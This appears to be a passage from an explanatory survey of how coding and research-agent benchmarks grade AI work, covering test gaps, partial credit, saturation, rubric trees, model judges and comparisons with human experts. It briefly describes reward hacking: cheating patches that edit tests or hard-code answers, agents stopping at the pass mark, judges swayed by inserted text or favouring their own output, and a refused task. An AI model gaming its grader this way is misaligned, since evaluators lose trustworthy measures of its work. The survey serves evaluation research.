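*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 877 patches from three systems that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so the researchers also ran the rest of each project's tests. Wu and colleagues report that this exposed 68 incorrect patches, about 8%. The researchers then generated new inputs and compared each patch's behaviour with that of the reference solution, which flagged 260 patches. They inspected 77 of those by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. A patch that behaves differently from the reference may be wrong, or it may handle a case the task didn't specify.

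Yu and colleagues built stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. An AI model wrote tests for code that the reference solution affects but the original tests never ran. It then wrote variants of the reference solution that passed the original tests, and a panel of three models voted on whether each variant was equivalent to the reference. The system loosened the new tests if a variant judged equivalent failed them, and added a test if a variant judged wrong passed.

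The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which dropped it to fifth place. Difficult tasks don't necessarily have thorough tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a much harder benchmark at the time, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6.

Stronger tests can easily become unfair. When the team checked its new tests for all 500 tasks by hand, it found that 53 tasks had tests tied to details of the reference solution, despite the automatic safeguards, and it had to revise or delete those tests. The 8% from the first study is the firmer estimate of false passes, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests behind it. The 19.8% depends on whether the AI-written tests check only what the issue requires. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, however, the team attributed 47 rejections to logic errors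 and 35 to incomplete fixes, which suggests that many of the rejections were deserved. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would not merge about half of even the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

An auditor can also look for false rejections without relying on which tasks models failed. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) covers 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used for training. Two AI models compared every test of the requested fix with the task description. When a test seemed to require an unstated detail, an agent wrote a "witness", a patch that followed the description but differed from the reference solution on that detail, and ran the tests on it. The auditors counted a false rejection only if the tests rejected the witness. By that standard, 1,091 tasks, or 48%, had tests that were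 too strict, and both models agreed on 963 of them. An AI model still judges whether a witness is a reasonable solution, but people can read the patch and check that judgement.

### The auditor's own interest

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audited. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* points out that the July audit of Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro came out as OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had also done badly on that benchmark. In Artificial Analysis's index, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another benchmark, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

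That is a reason to check the findings, but not a strong reason to reject them. Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark before OpenAI published anything, and the other audits of the same tasks found at least as many problems. OpenAI also had to retract its own recommendation after five months, and the February audit had discredited a benchmark OpenAI helped create.

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's verdicts on individual tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published its conclusions without saying which tasks it had judged broken. He wants every leaderboard to include an audit trail listing what reviewers removed and which hidden requirements the tests assume, along with a second score on any cleaner subset. Publishing the verdict for each task would be especially useful, because anyone could then recalculate old scores without the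 disputed tasks.

### Checking behaviour instead of code

The simplest protection against false rejections is to test what the software does rather than how the agent wrote it. A grader for the pylint task could run pyreverse on a small class with type hints and check whether the types appear in the diagram, whatever the agent called its functions. Most checks in ExpertCrowd-SWE (Vrdoljak et al.) follow this rule. They use a program's public interface, for example to add a job to a queue and remove it again, or to write a document to a database and read it back.

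When a test has to rely on a particular name or format, the prompt has to state it. SWE-Bench Pro added lists of requirements and interfaces to its task descriptions to make the tests fair. However, the V2 audit found that the longest lists often transcribed the reference solution, which gave away part of the answer.

The program that interprets the test logs also needs checking. Wu and colleagues report that an earlier audit changed the verdicts on 79 SWE-bench Verified patches just by repairing that program.

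### Calibration and control patches

Designers can test a grader by giving it work whose quality they already know. ExpertCrowd-SWE does this with several kinds of patch:

| Patch | Required result | Flaw it can expose | Tasks that have it (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Full marks on every check | A grader that rejects even the known answer | 100 |
| Untouched code, and a change that only adds a comment | Zero on every check | Checks that give credit for nothing | 100 |
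| Alternative valid solution | Pass | Overly strict tests | 35 |
| Lazy or empty patch | Low score | Low-coverage tests | 42 |
| Cheating patch | Fail | Loopholes in the grader | 30 |

The first two rows are *calibration*, and the system that builds each task doesn't produce it if either result is wrong. This catches broken graders early, but it can't catch most of the flaws described above, because it only shows that a grader can tell one correct answer from no answer. The pylint and SymPy tests meet the same basic conditions, since they fail on the old code and pass with the developer's fix.

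The remaining rows are *control patches*, which cover the cases in between. An alternative solution to the pylint task that used a different function name would have exposed the import problem. A lazy patch for the Django task could have left out the conversion to text. Cheating patches in ExpertCrowd-SWE edit the tests, hard-code answers for the graded inputs or disable the feature under test.

Only about half of the tasks have control patches, and 65 of the 100 include no alternative solution. For those 65, the evidence that the grader accepts other correct approaches comes from the rule about public interfaces and a review by a senior engineer, who checked each task and looked at trial runs by frontier models. That is more than SWE-bench had, but the engineer's review resembles the human review that let the pylint task through.

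Alternative solutions are probably scarce because someone has to solve the task again in a different way. Lazy patches take much less work. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit that deleted one block of changes at a time from reference solutions. On DeepSWE, another benchmark of original programming tasks with hand-written checks, a solution with a piece missing still got full marks on 36 of the 106 audited tasks. Some of the missing pieces may not have mattered, but each one gives the designer a specific place to check for a gap in the tests. The audit also ran the graders of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam and found that 27 accepted wrong work or rejected correct work. In one of these tasks, the agent has to list the genes that differ in activity. The grader took no marks off for wrongly listed genes, so an agent could safely list too many.

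Jarmak tested a benchmark for large companies' code with an even simpler control, an agent that just repeats the instructions back. Some graders gave it credit, and one that searched the answer for words already in the prompt gave it full marks.

Control patches only cover the alternatives and shortcuts that somebody thought of, so designers also need to keep checking graders against real runs. When several independently written solutions agree with one another but not with the grader, the software-revival team recommends investigating the grader, although models can share a misreading of the task. For runs that passed, *TestJack* (2026) uses an AI agent to look for submitted code that the tests never executed and write new tests that demonstrate any fault it finds. A second agent compares those tests with the task instructions before accepting them. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an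 independent judge regrade a sample of their agents' runs and to publish how often it disagrees with their graders.

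## Partial credit, continuous scores and judges

Even an error-free pass/fail grader can report only two results, which is enough for a bug that is either fixed or not but loses a lot of information about open-ended work. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 20 programming projects that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. It grades all of them pass or fail, including several whose results fall on a natural scale. In one, the agent arranges a program's instructions by hand for a custom processor, and it passes if the program is correct and runs in fewer than 1,250 cycles. A program that takes 1,251 cycles fails although it is as useful as one that takes 1,249, and going far below 1,250 earns nothing extra. Another task similarly sets a limit of 10,400 microseconds for a program on a graphics chip.

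An agent that knows the pass mark can also stop working once it reaches it, which is one reason Cole and colleagues did not include a pass mark in OWE-Bench.

A pass mark makes sense when a customer would reject any work below it, and a result like "solved 30% of the tasks" is easy to understand. Alternatives such as partial credit and continuous scores keep more information but are harder to interpret.

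### Weighted criteria, blockers and gates

One alternative is to split a task into several requirements and give credit for each. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the set of 100 programming tasks from Toptal, each task has a median of 10 weighted criteria. Adding up the credit alone would let an agent score well with a change that no project would accept, so Vrdoljak and colleagues use two further rules. A *blocker* is a criterion that the change must meet. If the change doesn't meet it, the score is capped, however good the rest is. A *gate* is a condition with no weight, such as leaving the project's existing tests untouched. If the change doesn't meet it, the score is zero.

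Let cᵢ be the score on criterion i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ its weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. Let κ be the task's cap. The score for a run is then

- 0, if any gate fails
- min(Σ wᵢcᵢ, κ), if every gate passes but a blocker fails
- Σ wᵢcᵢ, otherwise.

Suppose a task has criteria worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the last is a blocker, so failing it caps the score at 0.60. An agent that meets only the first two criteria earns 0.8, which the cap reduces to 0.60. If it also breaks a gate, it gets 0. An agent that meets only the first criterion keeps its 0.5, which is already below the cap.

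Partial credit makes the most difference among weaker models, which rarely finish a task:

| Model | Runs with full credit | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1.0% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.0% | 32.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.0% | 32.2% |

Pass/fail scoring would put all four models between 1% and 4%. Each model had five runs per task, so 1% is about five successes in 500 runs, and a few lucky runs could change the ranking. Partial credit also counts progress in the failed runs. It puts Gemini clearly ahead, but the other three are too close to separate.

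The two columns measure different things. DeepSeek finished three times as many runs as Qwen but has a slightly lower average. Someone who wants ready-to-use code would care more about the first column, since a change that earns 40% of the credit isn't necessarily 40% usable. Claude Opus 5.5, the top model, earned at least 0.4 in 83% of its runs but full credit in only 26.6%. The weights are also a matter of opinion. Vrdoljak and colleagues publish both columns, so they don't have to choose between them.

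Blockers capped the scores of 274 of the benchmark's 3,495 runs, and gates set another 80 to zero. Without these rules, Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 points higher and GPT-6 Astra 2.9 points higher, but the models' ranking would not have changed. The effect on a single task can be much larger. Vrdoljak and colleagues describe a task on cancelling jobs in Asynq, a job-queue library, where Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero in every run while DeepSeek averaged 75.6%.

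### Scores on a continuous scale

Many engineering results are already numbers, such as a running time, a cost or a forecasting error. The difficulty is combining them, because nobody can average seconds with the price of a concrete frame. Cole and colleagues first turn each result into a task reward, r. They then place the reward between two reference points, the starting baseline b, which is the reward for the solution the agent was given, and the ceiling c, which represents the best attainable result:

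score = max(0, min(1, (r − b) / (c − b))).

OWE-Bench subtracts the starting design's reward from the agent's, so the agent gets no credit for work that was already in the folder. It then divides the result by the gap between the starting reward and the ceiling. On the aircraft task, the starting design earns a reward of 0.227 and the ceiling is 1, so a design with a reward of 0.6 scores (0.6 − 0.227) / (1 − 0.227), or about 48%. On the concrete-building task, the starting reward is 0, so a reward of 0.6 scores 60%.

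The max and min in the formula clip the score, so any reward below the baseline counts as 0 and any reward above the ceiling counts as 1. An aircraft that can't fly earns a reward of 0, lower than the starting design's, but both appear on the leaderboard as 0%. An agent that takes a risk and ruins the design therefore scores no worse than one that returns the original.

The harder choice is where to put the ceiling. OWE-Bench's 26 tasks use five kinds:

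| Kind of ceiling | Tasks | What 100% means on one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 6 | The trained model solves every chess puzzle in both of two test runs |
| Estimated engineering bound | 6 | A program for a graphics chip closes 95% of the gap to its estimated top speed |
| Best known result plus a margin | 4 | Every building frame costs 0.37% less than the best known design |
| Model or reference solution | 8 | Graphics software uses 6.64 times fewer processor instructions, a figure from a cost model |
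| Target set by the task's authors | 2 | An aircraft reaches a 100-point cap based on hand-calibrated reference designs |

Equal percentages on two of these tasks may not represent equal achievements. A perfect score on the concrete task means slightly beating a known design, while on the chess task it means making no mistakes, which may be impossible for the small language model that the agent has to train.

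The scales also have different shapes. Most of the tasks with an engineering bound use a logarithmic reward. If p is the share of the gap to the bound that the agent has closed, the reward is

ln(1 / (1 − p)) / ln 20.

Closing half the gap earns 0.23, and closing half of what remains earns another 0.23. The reward reaches 1 when the agent has closed 95% of the gap. A score of 50% means the agent has closed about 78% of the gap, which would score 82% if the reward rose linearly to the same ceiling. Late improvements are usually harder to find, which is a good reason to give them more credit, but doing so makes the percentages harder to compare.

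Estimated ceilings can be wrong. The cost model behind the graphics-software task gives a range of 3.7 to 8.3 times fewer instructions, and the chosen ceiling is 6.64. If the score rose linearly from 0% for no improvement to 100% at the ceiling, an agent that made the software use three times fewer instructions would score 35% with the chosen ceiling, 74% with the lowest value in the range and 27% with the highest.

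An error like this affects every model on the task, so it matters less for comparing models than for judging how far they have come. It can still affect the overall ranking, because a ceiling that is too low stretches the differences between models on that task and gives it more influence over the average than other tasks have. Cole and colleagues warn that their scores allow only a rough comparison of the remaining room for improvement and aren't percentages of human ability. Some benchmarks instead use human experts' results as a reference point.

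### Saturation

A ceiling also determines how long a benchmark stays useful. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but far below that ceiling, the benchmark has *stagnated*, and better models may spread the scores out again. The definition of saturation does not include reaching human level, because models can differ from one another well above it.

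To measure how closely the leaders are bunched, Akhtar's team takes the gap between the first and fifth scores, s₁ and s₅, and divides it by the standard error of that gap, a measure of how much it could vary by chance:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when the gap is large compared with the noise. When calculating the noise, the team treats a test of n questions as if it had √n questions, so that very large datasets don't dominate the results.

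DeepSWE, the set of original programming tasks with hand-written checks, is an example of such bunching. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all score between 71.4% and 72.3%. With four models instead of five and the benchmark's 113 tasks, R is about 0.05 and the index is above 0.99. Counting all 113 tasks at full value still gives an index of about 0.98. But the index doesn't show whether the benchmark is saturated or stagnant, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. The remaining 28% of tasks could be hard, or their tests could be rejecting correct work.

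On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the same four models' scores span 34.8 points. Partial credit is only one reason for the wide spread. If only full-credit runs counted, Opus 5.5 and Astra would still be about 20 points ahead of the other two. Toptal also selected its tasks to be difficult for current models, and the two benchmarks use different harnesses.

Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and expert-curated ones resisted saturation better. Private test data made little difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence against keeping tasks secret. Benchmarks with free-form answers didn't clearly outlast multiple-choice ones either. But a free-form answer can still be graded as simply right or wrong, so we can't infer much about continuous scores from this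 result.

A continuous score postpones saturation because a task can still separate models after all of them have produced something that works. Once every model beats 1,250 cycles, passing SWE-Marathon's processor task will no longer distinguish between them, but their cycle counts still could. A continuous score also saturates once models reach its maximum. On OWE-Bench's aircraft task, one of 112 attempts has done so, with a design by Claude Fable 5.2. If that became common, OWE-Bench could raise the target and regrade the saved designs. It couldn't raise the target for the chess task, where the maximum is already solving every puzzle.

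### PaperBench's rubric tree

Some tasks have no convenient number to measure and too many parts for a short list of tests. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, has agents repeat the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. A complete attempt includes dozens of methods, settings and results, and an agent can get some right and others wrong.

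The team grades each attempt with a *rubric*, a list of requirements arranged as a tree. The root is the claim that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. Branches divide this into individual contributions, then into methods and experiments, and so on until an expert can check each requirement in under 15 minutes. The requirements at the ends of the branches are called leaves, and the 20 papers have 8,316 in total.

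Each leaf scores 1 or 0, and every node above the leaves scores the weighted average of the nodes directly below it. The root's score is the final result. Suppose a root has two branches, methods with weight 3 and results with weight 1. The agent satisfies three of four equally weighted leaves under methods and none under results. The branches score 0.75 and 0, so the root scores (3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0) / 4, or about 56%. The weights reflect how important each part is to the paper, which may have little relation to how hard it is to build.

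The leaves come in three types. *Code development* leaves check whether the agent's code appears to do the right thing. *Execution* leaves check whether that code has run. *Result match* leaves check whether the output supports the paper's finding. Before grading, the team copies the agent's work to a fresh machine and runs it there, which helps separate real results from numbers the agent typed in.

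In PaperBench's rubrics, only the result-match leaves measure whether the replication succeeded, and the others give partial credit. A score for code alone is a poor substitute for the full score. On a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades only the code, the scores of OpenAI's o1 correlated only 0.48 with its scores on the full benchmark.

Two engineers drafted each rubric and one of the paper's original authors checked it, which took several weeks per paper. The agents never see the rubric. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid, so a score of 56% depends partly on how the rubric's writers divided up the work.

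### Checking the judge

An expert would need tens of hours to grade one attempt, so the team uses a language model as the judge. For each leaf, the judge receives the paper, the requirement and the most relevant files from the agent's work, and decides whether the work meets the requirement.

To test the model's reliability as a judge, the researchers graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the model's verdicts with their own. They measured agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge gives undeserved credit or withholds deserved credit. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. Grading one attempt with it cost about $66, while an expert would cost about $1,200, assuming 12 hours of work at $100 an hour. The larger model o1 scored 0.84 and cost $830 per attempt.

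The judge's accuracy was also 0.83, so it misgraded roughly one leaf in six. Over hundreds of leaves, only some of those mistakes cancel out. If the judge wrongly rejected 17% of the good leaves and wrongly accepted 17% of the bad ones, an attempt that deserved 20% would get about 30%, and one that deserved 80% would get about 70%. The ranking would stay the same, but the gap would shrink from 60 points to about 40.

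Newer models are better judges. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had two groups of people independently label 2,458 pairs of a rubric item and an agent's output. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Each judge's score was the average of its accuracy on satisfied items and its accuracy on unsatisfied items. On research reports, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7, and the human labellers averaged 94.5. On coding work, the best judge, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4, and people scored 90.5.

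Coding was harder for most of the judges, probably because they had to read the record of everything the agent did, which averaged 49,400 tokens. In a simplified example based on a real case, a judge wrongly passed an assistant that had to avoid quoting its hidden instructions. When a user requested a secret key, the assistant refused and cited the hidden rule as the reason. The judge passed it for protecting the key and overlooked that it had revealed the rule.

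*SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for designing software specifications, also found that a model judge agreed with a human reviewer about as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other (89.9% and 89.6%). Both results depend on clear requirements. Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of their rubric items beforehand because the wording was ambiguous or nobody could verify the answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that with a good rubric, small, cheap models graded exams as well as expensive ones. Without a rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less with each other. But nearly all of the benefit came from including the official answer, which an open-ended engineering task may not have.

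### The case against model judges

Agreement between judges is easy to measure but can be misleading. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark with rubrics, one judge gave almost identical verdicts when it graded the same answers five times, but it could have been making the same mistakes each time. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics increased model judges' agreement with one another but not their agreement with people.

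On visual work in *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark based on real office work, two model judges ranked the results similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means identical order. But the correlation between the main judge and human raters was −0.26, compared with 0.79 on text. The human comparison covers only 24 items of each type, so the negative correlation may be partly chance, but checking only whether the judges agreed with each other would have missed the problem.

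Models acting as judges can also favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this on requirements that a program can check, so the correct verdicts were known. It measured how often each judge passed outputs that had failed a requirement. On a programming benchmark, most judges were more lenient towards their own failures than towards those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own, although it was right about 97% of the time overall and rarely made this mistake for any model. The bias can still matter when scores are close. On HealthBench, which covers medical conversations and uses more subjective requirements, it changed scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among judges from different companies reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

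Cole and colleagues exclude model judges from OWE-Bench's scoring, citing this bias and evidence that judges miss errors in code and that text inserted into an answer can sway them. Scores come only from running the agent's work, simulating it or comparing its geometry with the correct shape. Models help review the tasks and look for cheating, but people check any cheating the models report.

ExpertCrowd-SWE gives judges a small role, mainly for qualities that a maintainer would look for in a review and that tests can't easily capture. Ten of its 100 tasks have a model-graded criterion. These criteria carry an average of 8.5% of the weight in those tasks, or 0.85% of the whole benchmark. If none of them is a blocker, a judge that was always wrong would change a model's overall score by less than one point. The effect on a single task could be large, because a judged criterion can be worth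 up to 25% of the task's weight.

Desai and colleagues give their judge more influence over the final score. On four tasks in which agents build copies of products such as Slack, a model operates the finished application and grades its interface. The final score is the lower of the judge's score and the test score. The judge therefore can't raise the score of software that fails the tests, but one mistaken rejection can make an agent fail the entire task.

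Leaving judges out restricts a benchmark to work that a program can measure. A program can measure how fast code runs much more easily than whether another engineer will understand it. Limiting the judge's weight in the score seems a sensible compromise when most of a task can be tested. When little of it can, benchmark designers have to use a model judge, use human graders or leave that kind of work unmeasured.

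### When the experts disagree

Model judges are usually checked against human graders, but on some questions the graders disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Nobody can run a proposal to check whether it is right, so the benchmark uses experienced researchers' preferences as its answer key.

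The researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. To measure agreement, the team compared researchers' preferences with those of two others who had taken part in a different discussion, so that persuasion within a pair wouldn't inflate the result. Agreement was 53% before the discussions. Afterwards, it was 68% for the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a method would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

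For the final benchmark, the team kept only confident preferences in which the scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs, on which humans agreed an estimated 77% of the time. This estimate compares scores that may come from two different people, one for each proposal. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Disagreement like this keeps even an excellent judge from scoring 100%, but the limit isn't necessarily 77%. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability

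q² + (1 − q)².

For this to equal 77%, q has to be about 0.87. A judge that was always right would then match only about 87% of the answer key, because the rest of the key would be wrong. The actual limit could be higher, since the team filtered the answer key for confidence and it is probably more reliable than one typical researcher. If neither proposal is objectively better, there is no correct answer, and the best a model can do is predict which proposal most researchers prefer.

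The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, where guessing would give 50%. That is 37% of the way from guessing to the top of the scale if the top is 77%, and 27% if it is 87%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. More pairs would make the scores more precise, but adding the contested ones would lower human agreement again. Keeping only the clear cases leaves out many of the decisions on which a research team would most want a second opinion.

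## Comparing agents with human experts

An expert baseline is the result human experts reach on the same task under stated conditions. Most people have some idea of what a skilled engineer can do in a week, so a comparison with one is easier to interpret than a percentage of an estimated ceiling. But the human result depends on the conditions, and "better than experts" means little until a benchmark has settled several things:

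- *Who the experts are.* A good machine-learning researcher may never have worked on the kind of problem in the task.
- *Preparation.* Someone who starts cold spends the first hours reading.
- *Tools.* The main question now is whether the experts may use AI, and for which parts of the work.
- *Time and computing power.* According to Jiang and colleagues, the research benchmark RE-Bench gave its experts 8 hours each, and PaperBench gave its PhD researchers 48.
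- *Pay.* A contractor on an hourly rate has less reason to squeeze out a last improvement than a contestant who could win a prize.
- *Which attempt counts.* The best of several attempts is a much higher bar than a typical one.

In Buildrix, the building engineering benchmark, agents and engineers worked under very different conditions. Agents averaged 78 out of 100, and the engineers who had done the original projects averaged 84. An agent took 9 minutes on average and cost $0.58, while the engineers reported between 8 and 160 hours of work. However, the engineers had finished their projects before anyone wrote a scoring rubric, so they weren't trying to satisfy one. Their hours are self-reported and may include working out what to deliver, which the structured requests spelled out for the agents. Almost any correction for these differences would still leave the agents much faster, but it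 might eliminate the six-point difference in quality.

### How TasteVal sets up the contest

TasteVal, the benchmark for choosing and interpreting machine-learning experiments, controls many more of these conditions. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had experience in their task's subject and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. At least two researchers attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt at each became the expert baseline.

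Before the experts saw their task, the team gave them a short summary of the problem and paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a brief literature review. From then on, people and models worked under nearly the same rules. They described each experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on one H100 chip and reported the results. The coding agent was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

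A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Time spent thinking while the GPU is idle counts only towards the 120 hours. After each experiment that produces a scorable result, the participant sees its score on a validation set. The final result comes from a separate test set, whose scores stay hidden.

Using the same coding agent throughout keeps programming skill out of the comparison. Otherwise, a model could look like a better researcher than a person just because it writes code faster. Two other models check that research and coding stay separate. One rejects descriptions that dictate the code or leave research decisions to the coding agent, and the other sends back reports that contain test scores or research advice.

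This arrangement might hold back a model that would do better if it could see its own code. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs, and its result barely changed. This is reassuring only about models, because researchers who are used to reading their own code and logs might lose more from the arrangement.

### Two ways to measure a lead

Jaffe and Sherburn illustrate their two measures with one pair of runs. They rescale the scores so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert's final result gets 1. The expert uses the full 40 GPU hours. The model reaches 1 after 20 hours and ends at 1.5.

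The *compute multiplier* compares the GPU time each side needed to reach the same score. The model reached it in half the GPU time, so its compute multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2. The *performance multiplier* compares the final results regardless of how long they took, so it is 1.5 / 1 = 1.5.

Two runs rarely end at the same score, so the compute multiplier always uses the final score of the weaker run. Call that score s, and let t(s) be the hours at which a run first reached it. Then the multiplier is

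- 40 / t(s) for the model's run, if the model finished ahead
- t(s) / 40 for the expert's run, if the model finished behind.

For example, a model whose final score matches the expert's score after 10 hours has a multiplier of 10 / 40 = 0.25. The team ran each model six times per task and took the geometric mean of the results, so a 2x on one task and a 0.5x on another average to 1x.

The performance multiplier uses the same formula as OWE-Bench's scores, with the weak solution as the baseline and the best expert's result in place of the ceiling, but it can go above 1.

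Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest compute multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), but its final results were only 14% better than the experts'. It refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring the agents and experts on the other seven gives almost the same multiplier, 2.25. A run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
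|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

### Why only one of the trends speeds up

Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months. Since GPT-5.2's release that month, it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8). Both trends come from the same runs, so it seems odd that only the compute multiplier's growth sped up.

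The most likely explanation is that progress on a task slows down as the easy improvements run out, so a small improvement near the expert's final score takes the expert many hours. Suppose the expert scores 0.4 after 4 hours, 0.8 after 10 hours and 1.0 after 40 hours. If a new model ends at 0.8 where an older one ended at 0.4, the performance multiplier doubles and the compute multiplier rises from 0.1 to 0.25. If the next model ends at 1.0, the performance multiplier rises by only a quarter, but the compute multiplier quadruples, from 0.25 to 1.

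The results in the table fit this pattern. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the performance multiplier rose 2.4-fold and the compute multiplier rose 4-fold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose only 1.6-fold, while the compute multiplier rose about 8-fold.

The faster trend isn't good evidence that the models' final results have started to improve faster, because some of the acceleration may come from the models having reached the flat part of the experts' curves. The acceleration still helps anyone who is short of computing power. We also can't conclude that the performance trend has stayed the same. A statistical test for a change in that trend also points to December 2025 as the most likely date, but the evidence is too weak to rule out chance (p = 0.12).

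The choice of measure greatly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, partly because it assumes the rate on these small tasks also holds at the scale of a frontier lab.

### Scores beyond the human level

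The compute multiplier doesn't measure how far a model surpasses the expert. In the example, the model would get a 2 whether it ended at 1.5 or at 15, because the comparison stops at the expert's final score. Similarly, every run that ends below the expert's first submission gets the same value.

Jaffe and Sherburn deal with this by comparing each model with a reference near its own level. The references are GPT-4 for the oldest models, the human experts for those in the middle and Claude Opus 5.0 for the newest. To convert between references, they use models they can compare with both. If a model is 1.2 times as efficient as the experts and 0.8 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, Opus 5.0 is 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 times as efficient as the experts.

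The 2.3x for Opus 5.5 is therefore a converted figure, calculated from its lead over Opus 5.0 and Opus 5.0's estimated lead over people. The conversion treats the ratio between two references as the same at every score. Nobody can check this above the best human score, because there is no human time to compare with. The ratio also varies up to ninefold between tasks, so the team estimates it separately for each one. The median estimate of the doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months when the team skipped the conversion and compared every model directly with the experts, or changed other parts of the analysis.

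The performance multiplier does not have this limitation, but its size depends on the weak solution at the bottom of the scale. If that solution is worse, the expert's gain over it is larger, and any improvement on the expert looks smaller.

### How strong were the experts?

With 24 experts and eight tasks, the baseline on each task is the best of about three attempts. If experts' results on a task follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the average expert, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. Hiring more experts would have raised the baseline, possibly by a lot, since their results varied widely.

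The interval of 1.15 to 4.37 doesn't cover this uncertainty, because Jaffe and Sherburn repeatedly resampled the tasks and the models' runs but kept the human results fixed. The interval's lower end is above 1, which is good evidence that Opus 5.5 was more efficient than these 24 people at their best. It doesn't show how the model would compare with the best of a larger group.

In another respect, the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because it sets their average run against the best human attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn also say they trust the trend more than any single model's multiplier. That seems right, since a stronger group of experts would lower all the recent models' multipliers but might barely change the doubling time.

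The experts also had to get used to an odd way of working. The monitor rejected 5.6 experiment descriptions in the average human run and 0.5 in the average Opus 5.5 run, and three-quarters of the human rejections were for leaving out necessary details. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in their last ten GPU hours than in their first ten. Jaffe and Sherburn don't see the rejections as clear evidence that the set-up put the experts at a disadvantage, because rejected descriptions use no GPU time. No expert ran out of wall-clock time either. Still, dealing with rejections must have taken some effort, and a researcher with a month's practice might have done better.

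More GPU time might also have helped the experts, but the team found no clear sign that the experts would have overtaken the models with a larger budget. At every reduced budget of 10 hours or more, the multiplier for Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0 and 2.4.

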